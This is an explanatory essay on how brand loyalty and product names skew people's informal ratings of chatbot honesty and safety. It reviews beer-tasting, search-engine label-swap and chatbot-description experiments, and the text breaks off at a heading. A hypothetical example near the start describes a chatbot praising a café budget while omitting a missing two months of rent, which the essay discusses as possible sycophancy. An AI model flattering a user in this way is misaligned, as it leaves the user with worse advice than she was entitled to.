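# How loyalty to AI products distorts informal judgments of their honesty and safety

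## Loyalty, product names and judgments of honesty

People usually know an AI chatbot's name and maker when they judge how honest and safe it is. Knowing this can lead them to rate a product they are attached to higher and a rival lower, even when the two give much the same answers. Marketing researchers have looked for similar effects with beer, wine and cola for decades. With chatbots, such effects are relevant to safety because users' impressions influence rankings, reviews and public arguments over which systems deserve trust.

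In a hypothetical case, a user who has consulted the same chatbot daily for two years uploads a budget for a café she hopes to open and asks whether the plan is sound. The chatbot calls the plan careful and realistic and suggests a larger reserve for repairs, but it doesn't mention that she entered ten months of rent instead of twelve. She doesn't notice the mistake, and that evening she writes on a forum that this chatbot, unlike the others, has always been honest with her.

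Her post is an informal safety assessment, a judgment of a model's honesty, sycophancy or harmfulness that someone bases on everyday use, votes, reviews or posts rather than on a specified test. (The model is the trained system that produces the chatbot's answers.) A specified test might give the chatbot a hundred budgets with known errors and count how many errors it pointed out. The list of known errors would be the answer key, a set of independently established correct answers that anyone can use to check a rating.

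In such a test, honesty is how often a model is truthful when someone checks. In everyday use, honesty also depends on good faith, since a person who sincerely says something false is mistaken, not dishonest. But users can't inspect whatever in a model might correspond to good faith, so they can compare only checked statements. Perceived honesty is how truthful the model seems to its users, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had participants rate on a five-point scale whether a chatbot had given them a "balanced and objective perspective" and whether its main priority was helping them decide well. The café owner would probably have given top marks on both, and the missing rent would not have changed either score.

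Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If a user's budget leaves out rent and her chatbot doesn't notice, it is hard for her to tell from that one conversation whether the chatbot was sycophantic, because she has seen only how it responds to her own budget. It was flattering her if it would have caught the same error in a stranger's budget, and merely careless if it would have missed it there too.

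### What counts as loyalty

Loyalty here means a lasting preference for a company, product or model version that is stronger than its current performance justifies. Familiarity, habit and justified trust can look like loyalty from outside. Familiarity is knowing how to phrase a request and where the product tends to make mistakes. Habit is opening the same chatbot because the tab is already there. Justified trust rests on evidence, such as a user having checked fifty of the product's answers and found forty-eight correct. Users' reactions to bad news help to distinguish these cases. When the product makes more errors, a user with justified trust lowers her rating, a user with a habit may keep using it while admitting that it has got worse, and a loyal user still rates it as highly as before.

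Economists have tried to make the same distinction for groceries. In *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2016) reviewed studies that treat loyalty as a psychological cost of switching and others that explain brand choice by what consumers know about quality. They concluded that measured loyalty is typically too small to explain why some brands hold their market share for decades, and that missing information could be part of the reason. Two years of daily use may therefore reflect her not knowing how the alternatives would have done, rather than devotion.

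The review also separates qualities that buyers can check before purchase from those they can learn only through use, and it found mixed evidence on how quickly people learn the second kind. Honesty is even harder to judge through use. A drinker knows at the first sip whether he likes a beer, but the café owner may not learn about the rent until month eleven, or may never connect the shortfall with the chatbot.

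The effect also depends on what the user is loyal to. Someone loyal to a company may rate its new model highly on the first day, before the model has a track record. Someone loyal to a product keeps their good opinion of it through every update. Attachment to one model version can lower a user's opinion of the same company's next model, because it replaces something they wanted to keep.

### Why a loyal user's rating may be high

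The simplest reason is the name effect, the change that the displayed product name causes in a rating of identical content. It is a kind of expectation effect, a change in experience or rating that comes from what a user was told to expect of a system. If the café owner would have given the same answer a lower mark under a rival's name, the difference between the two marks is the name effect.

She may also have a style preference, meaning that she likes the tone, length or formatting of a model's answers even when its name is hidden. After two years she is used to short paragraphs and a warm first line, so a blunter chatbot may seem evasive or cold to her when it is neither.

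Selection also affects ratings. A user might try four chatbots and keep the one that suits her questions. Her high rating would be accurate for her but a poor guide for someone with different questions. Comparing products by the average rating each gets from its own users therefore compares groups of people who have already sorted themselves by taste.

Finally, she may be reasoning soundly from the chatbot's record. If its past answers proved correct when she checked them, she has a reason to believe the next one.

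Hiding the product's name removes only some of these influences. It stops the name effect. It also prevents the user from drawing an inference from the product's record, sound or not, because she needs the name to know which record applies. It doesn't change her style preference or the fact that her questions are ones her favourite chatbot handles well. A regular user may also recognise her own chatbot by its manner, a problem known as identity leakage, and the effects of knowing the name can then return.

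Raghubir, Tyebjee and Lin (2008), in *The Sense and Nonsense of Consumer Product Testing*, describe consumers as "blindly" loyal when their attitudes rest on brand cues that go beyond what is in the product. They argue that a blind taste test leaves smell, touch, sound and appearance in place, and that people are unaware of how much these sway them. They also warn that companies can go badly wrong by relying on such tests, citing Coca-Cola's launch of New Coke. The first criticism applies to chatbots too, since tone and layout remain when the name is removed. The warning about New Coke does not, because a drinks company wants to know what people will buy, which depends partly on branding, while someone assessing whether an answer is true does not want the brand to affect the result.

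### Whether it is rational to use the name

A defender of the café owner could reply that she would be foolish to ignore the product's name. She can't check every answer. A product that has been right before is more likely to be right now, and the name is the easiest summary of that history for her to use.

A user is correct to let a product's past record influence her rating when she is deciding what to believe. But if her rating is then used to test how good that record is, the record is counted twice, once as the reputation everybody started with and again within ratings that look like new evidence.

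In a hypothetical test, chatbot A has a reputation for being truthful 90 percent of the time and chatbot B for 70 percent, but both have since changed and are now truthful 80 percent of the time. Raters can check 40 percent of the answers, and on those they correctly score each product at 80. They score the other 60 percent by reputation. A's overall score is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 90 = 86, and B's is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74, so the test shows a 12-point gap between two equally truthful products. If those scores become the reputations for the next round, the gap falls to 7.2 points, and a round later to 4.3. Although the gap shrinks, each round looks like independent confirmation that A is better. Without names, raters would have to guess at the answers they can't check or leave them out. The scores would be noisier, but the errors would not systematically favour A.

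*What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), a column from CEPR, a network of economists, reports that reviewers for academic conferences use authors' names when they can see them. Hiding the names all but eliminated the difference in acceptance rates between students and more senior applicants, and reviewers could still screen papers on quality. This suggests that hiding names can reduce bias without losing much useful information. The comparison with AI products is imperfect because a reviewer has a whole paper to read and the expertise to judge it, while a user looking at an unfamiliar medical claim may have only the product's name to go on.

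Asking raters to disregard a visible name would be a milder remedy, but some evidence from language models, though not from people, suggests it may not work. In an experiment in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT ranked products with identical facts under different brand names. Even when told that the names were random and carried no information, it placed the same profile in the top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and 39 percent under another.

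### Allison and Uhl's beer experiment

The alternative is a blind comparison, in which the rater is not told which system produced which output. Pairwise arenas are public sites that do this for chatbots on a large scale. Users see two responses to one prompt and vote for the better one. The best-known demonstration in marketing is Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl's 1964 paper "Influence of Beer Brand Identification on Taste Perception", which tested whether beer drinkers could tell major brands apart without the labels.

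*Allison and Uhl Revisited* (Uhl and Mauser, 1979) describes the design. The tasters were adult beer drinkers in the American Midwest, and the beers were five well-known brands in 12-ounce brown bottles. For the unlabelled condition, the researchers soaked off the labels and wire-brushed the crowns. In the labelled condition, the tasters could see the brands. The researchers left the bottles at the tasters' homes and gave them a week to drink and rate the beers. The tasters rated qualities such as strength, body and bitterness on three-point scales and also gave a general rating of quality.

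A few hundred people took part in Allison and Uhl's beer-tasting study, according to the personal-finance magazine Money (2014). They rated their preferred brands higher when the beers were labeled, but showed almost no preference among unlabeled beers. Allison and Uhl concluded that the differences drinkers believed they tasted came mainly from the companies' marketing.

The result applies more narrowly than its reputation suggests. In a comment published in 1977, Allison and Uhl described the five beers as "basically undifferentiated"; they had picked brands that competed closely with one of their sponsor's. Uhl and Mauser later tested 240 students in Canada, using nine brands that covered the popular range and asking people to compare beers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. These tasters could tell lighter beers from heavier ones without labels. Labels changed judgments of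 strength, lightness, body and how filling a beer was, but not of bitterness, aftertaste, carbonation or smoothness. Overall preference did not shift significantly either, though the change came close to the strict 1 percent threshold, and with only 16 tasters for each pair of beers the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Together, the two studies suggest that a name can influence judgments most when the products are nearly alike, as may well be the case when two leading chatbots answer a routine question.

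*Probably Not the Best Lager in the World* (Galizzi and Garavaglia, 2012) tested directly whether attachment makes the effect larger, which neither of the previous experiments did. Galizzi and Garavaglia surveyed Italian management students about their favourite beers, and six weeks later had 60 of them score three lagers from 0 to 100, first blind and then with the bottles in view. As payment, each student received six bottles of the beer they had rated highest in one randomly chosen round, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The students generally failed to identify their favourite when tasting blind. Seeing the bottles changed the scores of all the brands, but more so for the brands people already preferred. So loyalty seems to enlarge the name effect, but people with no particular attachment show one too.

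Showing a product's name does not always help it. In *Half-Blind Tasting*, Goldstein (2020) gave 53 people two glasses of the same white wine, one from a bottle with its label and price showing and the other from a bottle in a paper bag. When the price shown was $50, about 60 percent chose the exposed bottle, but that group had only 18 people, too few to rule out chance. When the price was $5, 26 percent of 35 tasters chose it. By the same logic, hiding names could improve the score of a chatbot whose maker people dislike.

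It is also unclear why brand names change ratings. Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, noted that Allison and Uhl's tasters might have picked the "right" beer to please the experimenters, named their usual brand to stay consistent with their self-image, or gulped down a brand they expected to dislike. People rating chatbots may behave similarly, for example by defending a past choice or skimming a rival's answer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew* describes experiments in which learning that a beer contained balsamic vinegar changed tasters' judgment only if they learned it before the first sip. Williams ran a similar test with lemonade and found weak support for this pattern among men and none among women, so the result is not settled. If the pattern also holds for reading, a survey that shows the product's name beside the answer and hides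 it only during scoring would not remove the name's influence.

### A label swap in numbers

A blind comparison hides the product's name but doesn't measure how much the name affects judgments. To measure that, researchers use a label swap, which shows the same output under different names. Galizzi and Garavaglia did something close to this when they gave 15 of their 60 tasters the wrong bottles, and other researchers have put one search engine's results under another's brand. Goldstein could serve the same wine twice without anyone asking about it, but readers would recognise a repeated paragraph, so with text it is safer to split the raters into groups that each see a given answer under only one name.

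Suppose such an experiment asks people to rate the honesty of answers from two chatbots on a ten-point scale, and produces these invented averages:

| | Under name A | Under name B |
|---|---|---|
| A's answers | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| B's answers | 7.1 | 6.5 |

An ordinary comparison, which shows each product's answers under its own name, gives only two of these four figures, 7.5 for A and 6.5 for B. A leads by 1.0. Changing only the name (along either row) moves the score by 0.6, and changing only the answers (down either column) moves it by 0.4. So 0.6 of A's lead comes from the name and 0.4 from the answers.

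Real data would rarely divide so evenly. If A's answers had scored 6.7 under B's name, A's name would add 0.8 to the score of A's answers and 0.6 to the score of B's. A's answers would score 0.4 higher than B's under A's name and 0.2 higher under B's name. The averages are 0.7 for the name and 0.3 for the answers, which still add up to 1.0. An uneven pattern like this might mean that A's name helps more when the text also sounds like A.

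In the original example, a blind comparison should show a gap of about 0.4, provided that hiding the names doesn't otherwise change how people read. That gap wouldn't establish a difference in honesty, because raters may have liked A's tone. Only an answer key can show whether A's answers were more often true.

The 0.6 doesn't measure loyalty either. If half the raters use A regularly and its name adds 1.1 points to their ratings, while the other half have never used either product and the name adds only 0.1 to theirs, the average is still 0.6. Only the one-point difference between the groups could reflect attachment, and some of that may come from what A's users learned by checking its answers.

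## Identical search results shown under different brands

A search results page is mostly text and links, so a researcher can put one company's logo above another company's results without changing anything else. Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2008), in *The Effect of Brand on the Evaluation of IT System Performance*, did this with 32 students at a large American university. They wanted to know why a few search engines drew most of the traffic when earlier studies had found little difference in quality among the major ones.

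They picked four queries ("camping mexico", "laser removal", "manufactured home" and "techno music") from a log of about 1.5 million. They sent each query to Google, saved the first page of results and removed everything that identified Google. They then made four versions of each page, sixteen in all, by adding the header and footer of Google, Yahoo!, MSN Live Search or AI2RS, their own search engine, which the students had no reason to know. For each query, the links, their order and their formatting were the same under all four brands.

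Each student used a different page for each of the four queries, and the researchers varied the order of the brands. A moderator read out a scenario, and the student searched while thinking aloud. Afterwards the student opened every link they had skipped and judged whether it was relevant. The researchers converted these judgments into a precision score, which runs from 0 (no link on the page is relevant) to 1 (every link is).

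| Query | Yahoo! | Google | MSN | AI2RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| camping mexico | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| laser removal | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| manufactured home | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| techno music | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Average for the brand | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

### The 25 percent difference

People who cite this experiment usually quote a 25 percent difference between the best- and worst-rated brands. *Brand Awareness and the Evaluation of Search Results* (Jansen, Zhang and Zhang, 2007), a two-page conference poster on the same data, already reported that figure. Yahoo! scored 15.3 percent above the average of the four brands and AI2RS scored 10.3 percent below it, a gap of about 25 percent of the average. On the scale itself the gap is 0.10, which is like finding one and a half more relevant links on each page of fifteen.

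The gap may be even smaller. The 2008 paper divides the total ratings by 640, which it describes as 128 page views times 15 links, but 128 times 15 is 1,920. If 1,920 is the right divisor, every score falls to a third of its reported value and the gap is half a link, though the ratios between the brands stay the same.

A bigger problem is chance, which would have made the brands' scores differ somewhat even if nobody had looked at the logos. Different students rated each version of a page, and some people are more generous than others. With 128 page views spread over sixteen pages, each figure in the body of the table rests on about eight people. Jansen said in *Branding matters* (2007), Penn State's press release, that every engine "should have had the exact same score" because the results were identical, but this doesn't allow for differences between raters.

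Jansen and colleagues checked this in the 2008 paper with a binomial test, which usually counts how many ratings fall on either side of a midpoint. They found no significant difference between the engines. They gave this result one sentence, then called the differences "dramatic", and neither the poster nor the press release mentions a test. Given this result, the 25 percent is not a reliable measure of the size of the name effect. The names may still have had an effect, because a test of this kind ignores how far a rating lies from the midpoint, and 32 students are too few to reveal a modest effect.

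Loyalty also explains Google's scores poorly. Of the 32 students, 31 said they used Google, 10 used Yahoo! and one used MSN. Google scored only 0.7 percent above average, but it should have been clearly ahead if attachment to a familiar engine had raised the ratings. That small lead came from one query, "manufactured home", where Google scored 0.69. On each of the other three queries it had the lowest score of the four brands, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.34 for the engine nobody knew.

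The press release nevertheless said that searchers had "overwhelmingly favored Yahoo! and Google", and Jansen attributed the result to "emotional branding". He said he was surprised that Yahoo! came first, and suggested that people might have carried over their satisfaction with its other products. Equally, regular Google users might have expected more of Google, or recognised its formatting under the other logos. The researchers asked the students which engines they used but not how attached they were to them, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

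The order of the brands also depends on which ratings go into the average. For the links that students chose to open while searching, MSN scored 0.71, Google 0.69, Yahoo! 0.67 and AI2RS, the unknown engine, 0.64. AI2RS came last in both averages, and the researchers thought students had been choosier about its links. Its last place is the most consistent pattern in the data, and it suggests a small penalty for an unfamiliar name more than a reward for a favorite one, though AI2RS had the top score for the query "laser removal".

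Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009) published a longer version in a journal, again with 32 participants and the same four engines. In the abstract, they claim more cautiously that brand "played a role in the searching process" and that its effect varied between domains, meaning the subjects of the queries. They describe the design as a four-by-four factorial "confounded in four blocks", which means that each student saw only four of the sixteen combinations of brand and query. This works well for comparing the brands' overall averages, because every student saw every brand. It works less well for testing whether a brand's effect changes from query to query, because part of that variation is mixed up with differences between groups of students. Google's 0.69, for example, could partly reflect eight people who were easy to please. The design therefore gives the least support to the article's more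 interesting claim, that the effect of brand varied between domains.

### Larger tests of Google and Bing

In 2013, the polling company SurveyMonkey ran a larger and cruder label swap, showing 641 people two pages of results for "file taxes" and asking which they preferred. According to Current News World's *Study* (2013), 379 people saw Google's and Bing's results under their true names, and 262 saw them with the names exchanged. In both groups, more people chose the page labelled Google. The margin was roughly two to one in the group with exchanged names, according to BGR's *Bing's brand problem*. Google's results can't have been both better and worse than Bing's, so the label swayed some people unless the two groups happened to differ a lot in taste. How far this extends beyond one query about taxes is unknown.

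The label doesn't account for all of Google's lead, though. Microsoft had advertised that people preferred Bing by nearly two to one in blind tests. Ayres, Atiq and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Experiment Assessing the Accuracy of Microsoft's "Bing It On" Challenge*, sent paid participants to Microsoft's test site and found that 53 percent preferred Google and 41 percent Bing. Participants were less likely to prefer Bing when they searched for popular terms or ones they had chosen themselves. Yet Bing (2013) announced that British users had preferred its results in a blind test of the country's most popular searches. Microsoft had an interest in that outcome, but the disagreement also shows how much a blind comparison can depend on who chooses the search terms.

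When their names were hidden, Google and Bing seem to have been fairly close, with Google perhaps somewhat ahead. Yet Google handles about 90 percent of the world's searches. This could be because of loyalty, or because most people don't know what Bing is like.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested these explanations on people's real searches. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay. A total of 2,354 people installed a browser extension that logged which search engine they used, and the 1,461 who kept it for two months make up the results. At the start, 96 percent of the participants did most of their searching on Google. The researchers divided these Google users at random into four groups:

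- The control group read instructions for changing browser bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got step-by-step help with setting it.
- The default change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change back.
- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. After that they had to choose a default again, this time without payment.

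Of the people who only had to choose a search engine, 1.2 percent switched to Bing, or about two of the 149 in the group. On its own, this looks like strong loyalty, because the researchers had removed the effort of switching and made everyone think about the choice.

The results from the bonus group make devotion a much less likely explanation. In return for $10, 58 percent of Google users in that group switched to Bing for two weeks, and 33 percent of the switchers chose to keep it after the two weeks ended. The switchers were presumably the people who minded Bing least, so it is fairer to compare whole groups, including everyone who refused the money. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22 percent of the searches in the bonus group and 2.5 percent in the active choice group. Both groups had faced the same free choice, but the bonus group had also received the $10 offer, which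 paid for two weeks of Bing use among those who accepted.

Opinions moved too. Participants compared the two engines on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Among those who accepted the $10, the average for overall quality started at −1.43 and rose by 0.53, or about 0.6 standard deviations. That closed about a third of the gap, so on average they still thought Google was better, only by less. Two thirds of the people who kept Bing said that it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said that they had got used to it. (They could give both reasons.)

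By contrast, Bing users who were paid to use Google for two weeks were no more likely to stay with it than Bing users who were only required to choose a search engine. The first group made 16 percent of their searches on Google, and the second made 18 percent. Allcott and colleagues infer that Bing users already had a fair idea of Google's quality. That is plausible, since most people who own a computer have used Google at some point. However, the groups had only about thirty people each.

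Many preferences were also weak, since an offer of $1 to switch for two weeks was enough to bring Bing's share of searches to 31 percent. At $25, Bing's share was still only 74 percent, so some people do strongly prefer Google. Any truly loyal users are probably among them, but a strong preference may also just reflect good reasons for liking Google better. The researchers' model has no separate term for loyalty, so any loyalty would be included in each person's individual taste for one engine, along with every ordinary reason for liking it.

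### Forgetting to switch back

Inattention explains another part of Google's share. In the default change group, 81 percent of the Google users took the $10 and switched to Bing for two days. They were then free to switch back, but Bing still had 66 percent of their searches a week later and 46 percent after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 38 percent of those still using Bing said they wanted to keep using it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

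Someone who felt strongly about Google would surely have noticed its absence within two months. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of users never reconsider their default search engine, whichever it is. Such a user looks loyal to Google for years, but would look just as loyal to Bing if their default changed.

In the researchers' simulation of the American desktop market, Google's share falls from 89 to 80 percent if everyone knows how good Bing is, and to 76 percent if people are also attentive and can switch without effort. Most users would still choose Google. The experiment shows that a low opinion of a rival can come from never having used it, and that ordinary use can partly correct that opinion. It doesn't measure the effect of the brand name, because everyone could see which engine they were using.

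### Deliberately worse results

For half of the Google users in the $10 bonus group, the extension also reversed the order of the ordinary links on each page of Bing results without notifying them, so the best links tended to appear at the bottom.

People noticed that something was wrong when the results were reversed. They clicked on the top link 15 percentage points less often and rated Bing's quality lower. Two weeks of use raised Bing's overall rating by 0.54 points with normal results, but by only about 0.16 with reversed ones. Its rating for the relevance of links rose by 0.26 with normal results and fell by 0.14 with reversed ones. This means that before the experiment, Google users had imagined Bing's links to be almost as bad as Bing's links in the wrong order.

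Yet Allcott and colleagues detected no significant change in how much people used Bing afterwards. They estimated a drop of 3.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9, which is compatible with no drop or a drop of about 9 points, so the result doesn't show that quality made no difference to use. But people can evidently rate a product lower and keep using it, at least for a while, so continued use is a poor substitute for asking them what they think.

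The privacy ratings are relevant to judgments of honesty. Using Bing for two weeks seems to have corrected a mistaken belief about search results, but people also rated Bing 0.47 points higher on privacy relative to Google afterward. Searching for recipes and flight times tells a user almost nothing about what Microsoft does with the data. Some participants may have read about the subject, but it seems more likely that a better overall impression of Bing raised their rating of a quality they couldn't observe. Consistent with this, people who got the reversed results rated Bing's privacy slightly lower than people who got the normal ones, though the difference was only marginally significant.

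### From search engines to chatbots

Inexperience probably distorts opinions of chatbots in much the same way. The café owner has used one chatbot for two years, so her opinion of the others must come from something else, such as an old trial, a news story or a friend. She could get the comparison wrong without feeling any affection for her own chatbot. The search participants also rated AI chat. Google users slightly favoured Google at first (−0.34), but moved 0.64 points towards Bing after using it for two weeks. This is only a hint about chatbots, because the participants were rating one feature of a search engine.

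Trying a rival chatbot should be less informative than trying a rival search engine, partly because chatbots differ more in style. Jansen's team could swap the logos on search results because links look much the same everywhere, whereas each chatbot's answers have their own tone, length and layout. Somebody who tries a new chatbot for two weeks has to get used to its style as well as find out how good it is, so early ratings may mostly reflect annoyance at the change, and later ratings may mostly reflect that annoyance wearing off. Even with search results, Allcott and colleagues couldn't fully separate learning about Bing from getting used to it, and this would be harder with chatbots.

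The other difference is that a chatbot's mistakes, like the café owner's missing rent, are harder to notice than bad search results. Searchers rated the reversed pages lower without being told about the reversal, presumably because a useless link is obvious within seconds. In two weeks with a rival chatbot, the café owner could learn whether it is quick, pleasant and good at following instructions, but very little about whether it is honest. If honesty ratings follow the same pattern as the privacy ratings, her opinion of its honesty would rise anyway.

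## Chatbot answers rated under different descriptions

Two weeks with Bing changed people's expectations and their experience at the same time. To isolate expectations, researchers can give everyone the same AI system and change only the description. Any difference in ratings then comes from expectations. An early version of this experiment used no working AI.

### Sham AI

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI system would watch them through their webcam and choose word puzzles of a suitable difficulty. No such system existed, and everyone got the same puzzles. In two online experiments, with 369 and 100 people, participants who believed they had AI support expected to do better and still had a high opinion of their performance afterwards. Their error rates did not differ significantly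 from other participants'.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to produce low expectations instead. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. About half of them read that the AI system had worsened other people's performance and was "unreliable" and "risky", while the rest read praise. Both groups expected to do better with the sham AI than without it, and an online replication with 95 people again found that bad descriptions didn't lower expectations. A few critical sentences may not be enough to overcome what people already believe about AI.

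Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied something closer to perceived honesty in a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They reported that shaping people's beliefs about an AI system before they use it can make the system seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

### Six models and their landing pages

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last while people work with a real chatbot. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific and gave each person one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4).

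Each participant first saw a landing page with a model's name, its release year, the date at which its knowledge ended, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page also compared the model with others from the same company. For two thirds of the participants, it described a different model from the one they were about to use. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5, which made them "oversold", or the other way round, which made them "undersold". Each cell of this grid had 18 people:

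| Model actually used | Page for the weakest model | Page for the middle model | Page for the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Strongest | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

After a short check that they had understood the page, the participants worked with the chatbot on three tasks. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task won $10.

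Participants filled in two questionnaires about the model before the tasks and again afterwards. One covered usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale. The other covered perceived intelligence on a seven-point scale, with pairs of words such as "ignorant" and "knowledgeable" or "irresponsible" and "responsible". Neither included a question about honesty. GPT-5 then graded the finished work from 1 to 5.

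### Ratings before and after use

Before the tasks, oversold participants rated the model's intelligence 5.46 on average, matched participants 5.33 and undersold participants 4.79. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.66 standard deviations. The averages for usefulness and ease of use, in the same order, were 4.21, 4.05 and 3.96, with a gap of 0.43 standard deviations.

Most of the difference in perceived intelligence came from the unflattering page. Compared with an accurate page, it lowered ratings by 0.54 points, while a flattering page raised them by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. Participants in Jansen's experiment also rated the unknown search engine lower, though by a smaller amount. It is less clear why the unflattering page worked here when Kloft's warnings had failed. Perhaps people find it easier to believe that one AI model is worse than another than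 that AI is no help.

One passage in the paper places the first questionnaires before the landing page, in which case the page couldn't have caused these differences. Everywhere else, the paper describes the questionnaires as coming after the page, so the passage is probably a wording error.

After the tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen. Morabito and colleagues say the gap narrowed but didn't close, and the paper's title depends on this claim. But they don't give the groups' average ratings after use, or test whether the remaining gap was bigger than chance would produce.

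Morabito and colleagues do show that ratings rose more the further a page had undersold the model, and fell more the further it had oversold it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pattern measures how much of the pages' influence wore off and can't show how much was left. Suppose two people use the same model, and their landing pages lead one to start with a rating of 5.5 and the other with 4.8. If the pages' influence disappeared completely, both might finish at 5.2, a fall of 0.3 and a rise of 0.4. If the influence lasted in full, both ratings would move by the same amount.

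On the other hand, the grid gave oversold participants worse models. Two thirds of them used the weakest model in its family and none used the strongest, while the reverse was true for undersold participants. If oversold participants still gave higher ratings after three tasks, the landing page must have influenced them more than the gap in ratings alone suggests. This design makes some lasting effect seem likely to me, but its size is unknown.

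The same imbalance complicates the findings on behaviour. In the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages than undersold ones, and their entries were closer to the chatbot's wording (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 would be an exact copy). Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the descriptions. But people whose chatbot writes unfunny acronyms are likely to keep asking for more, whatever description they read. Comparing people who used the same model after reading different descriptions would separate the two explanations.

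### Expectations and the quality of the work

The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.44 for the model's tier and 0.14 for the description, and the latter could have been due to chance. Better models led to better job applications and acronyms but made no clear difference to the pictures, which the same image generator drew for everyone.

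Changes in people's opinions of the model were more closely related to whether it had met their expectations, and to how much confidence they had gained, than to the quality of their work. People whose work was one standard deviation better than average changed their rating of the model's usefulness by almost exactly as much as everyone else (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations), and their rating of its intelligence by only 0.11 more, which was not significant. For people who were one standard deviation above average in saying that the model had met their expectations, the differences were 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence. For people whose gain in confidence about doing the tasks with the chatbot was one standard deviation above average, they were 0.47 and 0.36.

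The result for expectations partly reflects an overlap between the questions, because a person who says that a chatbot exceeded her expectations has more or less said that her opinion of it went up. Morabito and colleagues reply that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales, and that confidence concerns the user's own ability. The second point is stronger, although the confidence questions also mention the chatbot.

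Imprecise grading may also help explain why better work was not linked to a better opinion of the model. On a sample of the work, GPT-5's grades correlated at only 0.30 with the average grades of three human raters, and at 0.16 for the acronyms. The human raters agreed with one another about as poorly. Random error in grades like these would hide a modest link.

The participants never saw the grades either, so someone who sent off a weak job application could feel that the session had gone well, much as the café owner did with her ten months of rent. The experiment supports the claim that people's opinions of a chatbot are a poor guide to the quality of the work they do with it. The data don't establish the title's stronger claim, that people rate the pitch and not the product.

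The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a name, because the landing page changed the name and the scores together and never presented an OpenAI model as one of Anthropic's. Morabito and colleagues asked how often participants used chatbots and how comfortable they were with them, and neither changed the effect of the description. They didn't ask what participants already thought of GPT or Claude, so the experiment can't show how a loyal user would have reacted.

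### Choosing the smaller model

Outside experiments, people often pick a model themselves, with only a vague idea of what a name like "mini" or "Pro" implies. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 participants chose between a large language model and a smaller one that used less energy. Disclosing the energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the smaller model by more than twelve. For example, if one person in five would have chosen it without the disclosure, multiplying the odds by twelve would raise that to three in four.

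People who chose the small model and people who chose the large one wrote similar prompts, but those with the small model were less satisfied and thought the quality was lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Both groups had picked their own model, so a wish to defend their choice can't explain why one group was less satisfied.

But the participants sorted themselves into these groups. People who worry about AI's energy use may be harder for any chatbot to please, and might have rated the large model low too. A fairer test would compare everyone who saw the energy information with everyone who didn't, whichever model they chose. Even then, reading about energy use might spoil some people's enjoyment.

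### An American chatbot and a Chinese one

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested whether a chatbot's description affects how well it persuades people. They asked 403 Americans how far they agreed with a statement, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. Participants then read about a new chatbot, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. The researchers had invented both names, and every participant actually debated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against their opinion for three rounds.

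The debates raised people's average agreement with the chatbot's side from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale. The size of the change did not differ significantly between the two labels.

The label did affect trust. Before the debate, participants rated the chatbot's competence, and its benevolence and integrity, for instance whether it "likely cares about our well-being". They rated the supposedly Chinese chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on benevolence and integrity, but the same on competence. Integrity is close to honesty, so the label probably lowers perceived honesty too.

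After the debate, participants rated the chatbot as similarly objective under both labels. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the questions about trust, which is a different quality from objectivity, so the original gap in trust may have remained after the conversation.

Inattention probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect on persuasion, because the researchers excluded 40 people who failed to recall the chatbot's name or origin. That left 181 people in the American condition and 222 in the Chinese one. If people forgot one label more often than the other, the exclusions might have made the two groups less comparable.

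The transcripts match the survey results. GPT-5.5 rated the opinions in all 1,209 participant messages without being told which label each participant had seen, and its ratings showed that people moved towards the chatbot's side at the same pace under both labels. Only ten messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, four in the American condition and six in the Chinese one.

### Warnings about political bias

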